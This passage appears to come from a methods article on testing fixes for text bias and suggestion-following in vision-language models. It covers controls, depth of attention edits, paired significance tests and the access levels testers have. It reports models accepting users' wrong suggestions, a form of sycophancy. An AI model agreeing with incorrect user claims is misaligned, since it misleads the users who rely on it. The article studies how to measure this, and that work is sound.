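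After preference training, the model rejects nearly all wrong suggestions, but it also rejects more than 98% of right ones, even though its training data included examples of accepting them. A test that used only wrong suggestions would therefore make the training look like a near-complete solution. Raising image attention in the lower layers mostly damages the model, whose first answers become little better than random guesses among four options.

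Li and colleagues conclude that too little image attention in the upper layers is a cause of the problem, because boosting it there reduces the problem without harming first answers. However, the boost made the model accept both right and wrong suggestions less often, by about 30 points each, so it became harder to persuade but no better at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Only supervised fine-tuning clearly improved its ability to tell them apart.

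The comparison is imperfect because correct suggestions follow only questions that the model first answered incorrectly, and those are probably harder. The image also supports the correct suggestion, so a model could accept it based on the image rather than because the user suggested it. The black-and-white item rules this out.

Another variant can show whether a model uses the text or only copies a word from it. *EchoBench* (2025), a medical benchmark, gives models hints that don't state the answer, on the reasoning that a model merely agreeing with the user would gain little from them. For the black-and-white banana, the added sentence could be "Someone painted this banana the color of a clear daytime sky."

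Tests of language priors also need cases where the prior is right, because it usually is. Zhou and colleagues tested contrastive decoding on pairs of claims about an image, such as "the bus is yellow" and "the bus is red". They replaced the model's image tokens with an average vector and subtracted the resulting scores from the original ones. On the 521 difficult pairs, where the scores without the image favored the wrong claim, this raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy by 13.4 points, or about 70 pairs. On the full set of 2,378 pairs, accuracy fell by 0.4 points, or about 10 pairs, so the method must have lost about 80 of the other pairs. The 13-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points on the difficult pairs but lost 4.9 points overall. A test made up only of conflict items would have missed these losses, but ordinary images with neutral questions can reveal them.

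### Controls

A higher score on the conflict items can have causes other than the proposed one. Each control in the table tests for one of them.

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Same boost on random heads in the same layers | Any disturbance of that size would help |
| Same boost on an irrelevant image region | Extra image attention helps wherever it goes |
| Same prompt, decoding and token cutoff for both versions | The gain comes from a weak baseline |
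| Answers of equal length | The model makes fewer errors because it says less |
| Strength chosen on separate images | The gain comes from picking the luckiest setting |
| Attention edit and contrastive decoding run separately and together | One part does all the work |
| Answer options alone, and in every order | Wording or position gives the answer away |
| Ordinary text questions | The edit damages general language ability |

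For a fair comparison, random heads have to come from the same layers as the selected heads. Sandhu and colleagues drew as many random heads from each layer as they had selected there, excluded the selected heads, and repeated the same training. Similarly, an irrelevant image region used as a control should cover as many image tokens as the relevant region and receive as much extra attention. Applying the same boost to both regions isn't enough, because it adds less attention to a region that starts with less.

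Output length matters little when the answer is one color, but it matters if the paper also claims better captions. Sandhu and colleagues say the most important control missing from their study is a fully length-matched comparison with human ratings. One option is to cut both captions after the same number of object mentions and also report the full captions' recall.

Once the strength of an edit has been tuned, it should stay fixed, including in tests on other tasks. Zhou and colleagues tuned an adjustment that amplifies the difference between a model's final scores and its scores at an earlier layer. On POPE's adversarial split, it raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and InternVL3.5-8B by 3.3, 3.9 and 7.1 points. With the same settings, the models' MME scores changed by −9.9, +2.5 and −6.0 points.

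Shortcut tests show how much of a score the text could produce. In *Modality Fault Lines*, 14 models answered 273 four-option questions that came with text, audio, and images or video. Average accuracy was 30.0% from the options alone, 32.5% with the question added, 41.0% with all the text, and 73.8% with all the inputs. Guessing would give 25%. Kang and colleagues also presented the options in four orders, so that each option appeared once in every position. Accuracy in the worst order was 2.3 points below the average, a difference as large as some of the gains that attention methods report.

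Kang and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that a damaged image hurt all 14 models more than a missing one. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 58.1% without vision and at least 70.4% under every kind of visual damage at the highest severity. If the claim were true, it would be a reason not to use noise as the no-image condition.

An edit to image tokens, such as PAI's, has no effect when the input has no image, so a text-only benchmark would show no harm from it. The tester should leave a photograph in the input and ask text questions that don't need it, as in the control suggested for the pruning test. Methods that change heads or retrain the model need ordinary text benchmarks too. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) reviews a head edit that raised a text model's score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5 to 42.3, but also raised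 its prediction loss on ordinary web text from 2.16 to 2.41.

### The depth of the edit

An edit may fail because the idea is wrong or because it acts too late in the model. To test the effect of position separately from size, Zhou and colleagues removed the visual contribution to the model's internal vectors one decoder layer at a time, rescaling the change to the same size at every layer. They then measured how much the final output probabilities changed.

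In all six models, edits in earlier layers had much larger effects than edits in later layers. Zhou and colleagues define the Evidence Anchoring Boundary as the earliest layer after the peak where the effect drops below 10% of the peak and mostly stays below that level. They located the boundary with 48 questions and tested it on another 72. The boundary was layer 12 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 16 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 40 of 64 in Qwen2.5-VL-32B. On the 72 test questions, edits before the boundary had 14 to 26 times the effect of edits after it.

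The 10% rule itself partly explains the large ratio. Results on the new questions show that the pattern is stable, but they don't establish a sharp transition, because a gradual decline could meet the same definition. The boundary is also specific to this edit. Moving attention away from the system prompt in the last eight layers of LLaVA-1.5, well past layer 12, changed many answers.

Testers should measure how the effect of an attention edit varies with depth for each method. They can apply the edit to successive groups of layers, move the same amount of attention weight in each, and record how much the output changes. If the output barely changes at the chosen depth, a failure on conflict items is weak evidence about whether attention to the image matters. Even if the output changes a lot, the tester still has to check whether the answers improve.

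### Counting fixed and broken answers

Suppose an edit raises accuracy on 300 conflict items from 60% (180 correct answers) to 66% (198). It may have fixed 30 answers and broken 12, or fixed 70 and broken 52. The net gain is 18 either way, but in the second case the edit does far more damage and the gain is weaker evidence of improvement.

McNemar's test compares the number of fixed answers, b, with the number of broken ones, c. It ignores items on which both versions are right or both are wrong:

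$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

| Fixed | Broken | χ² | p | Gain, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 | 7.71 | 0.0055 | 6 points (1.8 to 10.2) |
| 70 | 52 | 2.66 | 0.10 | 6 points (−1.2 to 13.2) |

If the edit had no real effect, a difference at least this large would occur about once in 180 tests in the first case and once in ten in the second. A test that treats the two scores as coming from unrelated sets of questions gives p = 0.13 in both cases, because it ignores how often individual answers changed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point gain at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 300 items if answers change as rarely as in the first case, and about 880 if they change as often as in the second.

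When few answers change, an exact test is safer than the formula. Zhou and colleagues report a gain of 2.96 points on 135 items, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 6.67 from resampling the images. The interval excludes zero, but the gain is a net of only four answers. Even if the method fixed four and broke none, the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.125, close to the 0.13 from their paired test.

Several questions about one image aren't independent evidence, so Zhou and colleagues keep all the questions about an image together when they resample. The tester should also name the main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple testing. Kang and colleagues use the Holm method, which sets a stricter threshold when a study runs many tests.

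The items where the text is right need a different standard, because failing to find a significant loss doesn't show that there is none. The tester can decide beforehand that a loss of up to three percentage points is acceptable, then require the whole 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy to lie above −3. With 300 items, 10 fixed and 10 broken answers give an interval of about −2.9 to 2.9, which just passes. With 20 fixed and 20 broken, accuracy would also be unchanged, but the interval would be too wide to pass.

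### Which models outsiders can test

The conflict items need only a model that accepts images and returns text, so anyone can run them on commercial models. The other parts of the test need more access to the model.

| Access | What a tester can do |
|---|---|
| Text replies only | Measure accuracy, trap answers and refusals in every condition |
| Full output probabilities | Also measure dependence on the image and run contrastive decoding |
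| Weights and internal computations | Also edit attention, with random-head and wrong-region controls |
| Training data and code | Also compare dual attention with an identically trained ordinary model |

Hong and Quan had to leave out closed models because their measures require the probability of every token in the vocabulary. Attention edits require even more access to the model, so outsiders can test them only on models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen3-VL. Results for LLaVA-1.5 alone aren't enough, because gains have been much smaller in newer models.

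The developer of a closed model can run the full test internally. Outsiders can compare the old and new versions on the conflict items, but the versions usually differ in training data and much else, so the comparison can show that text bias fell but not that a change in attention caused it. Commercial services may also process inputs in undisclosed ways, as Kang and colleagues point out, so an edited picture may not reach the model as the tester made it.

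A model trained with dual attention has no unedited version to compare against, so the fair baseline is a second model trained with ordinary attention on the same data for the same number of steps. Because two training runs can differ by chance, a convincing comparison would repeat both several times.
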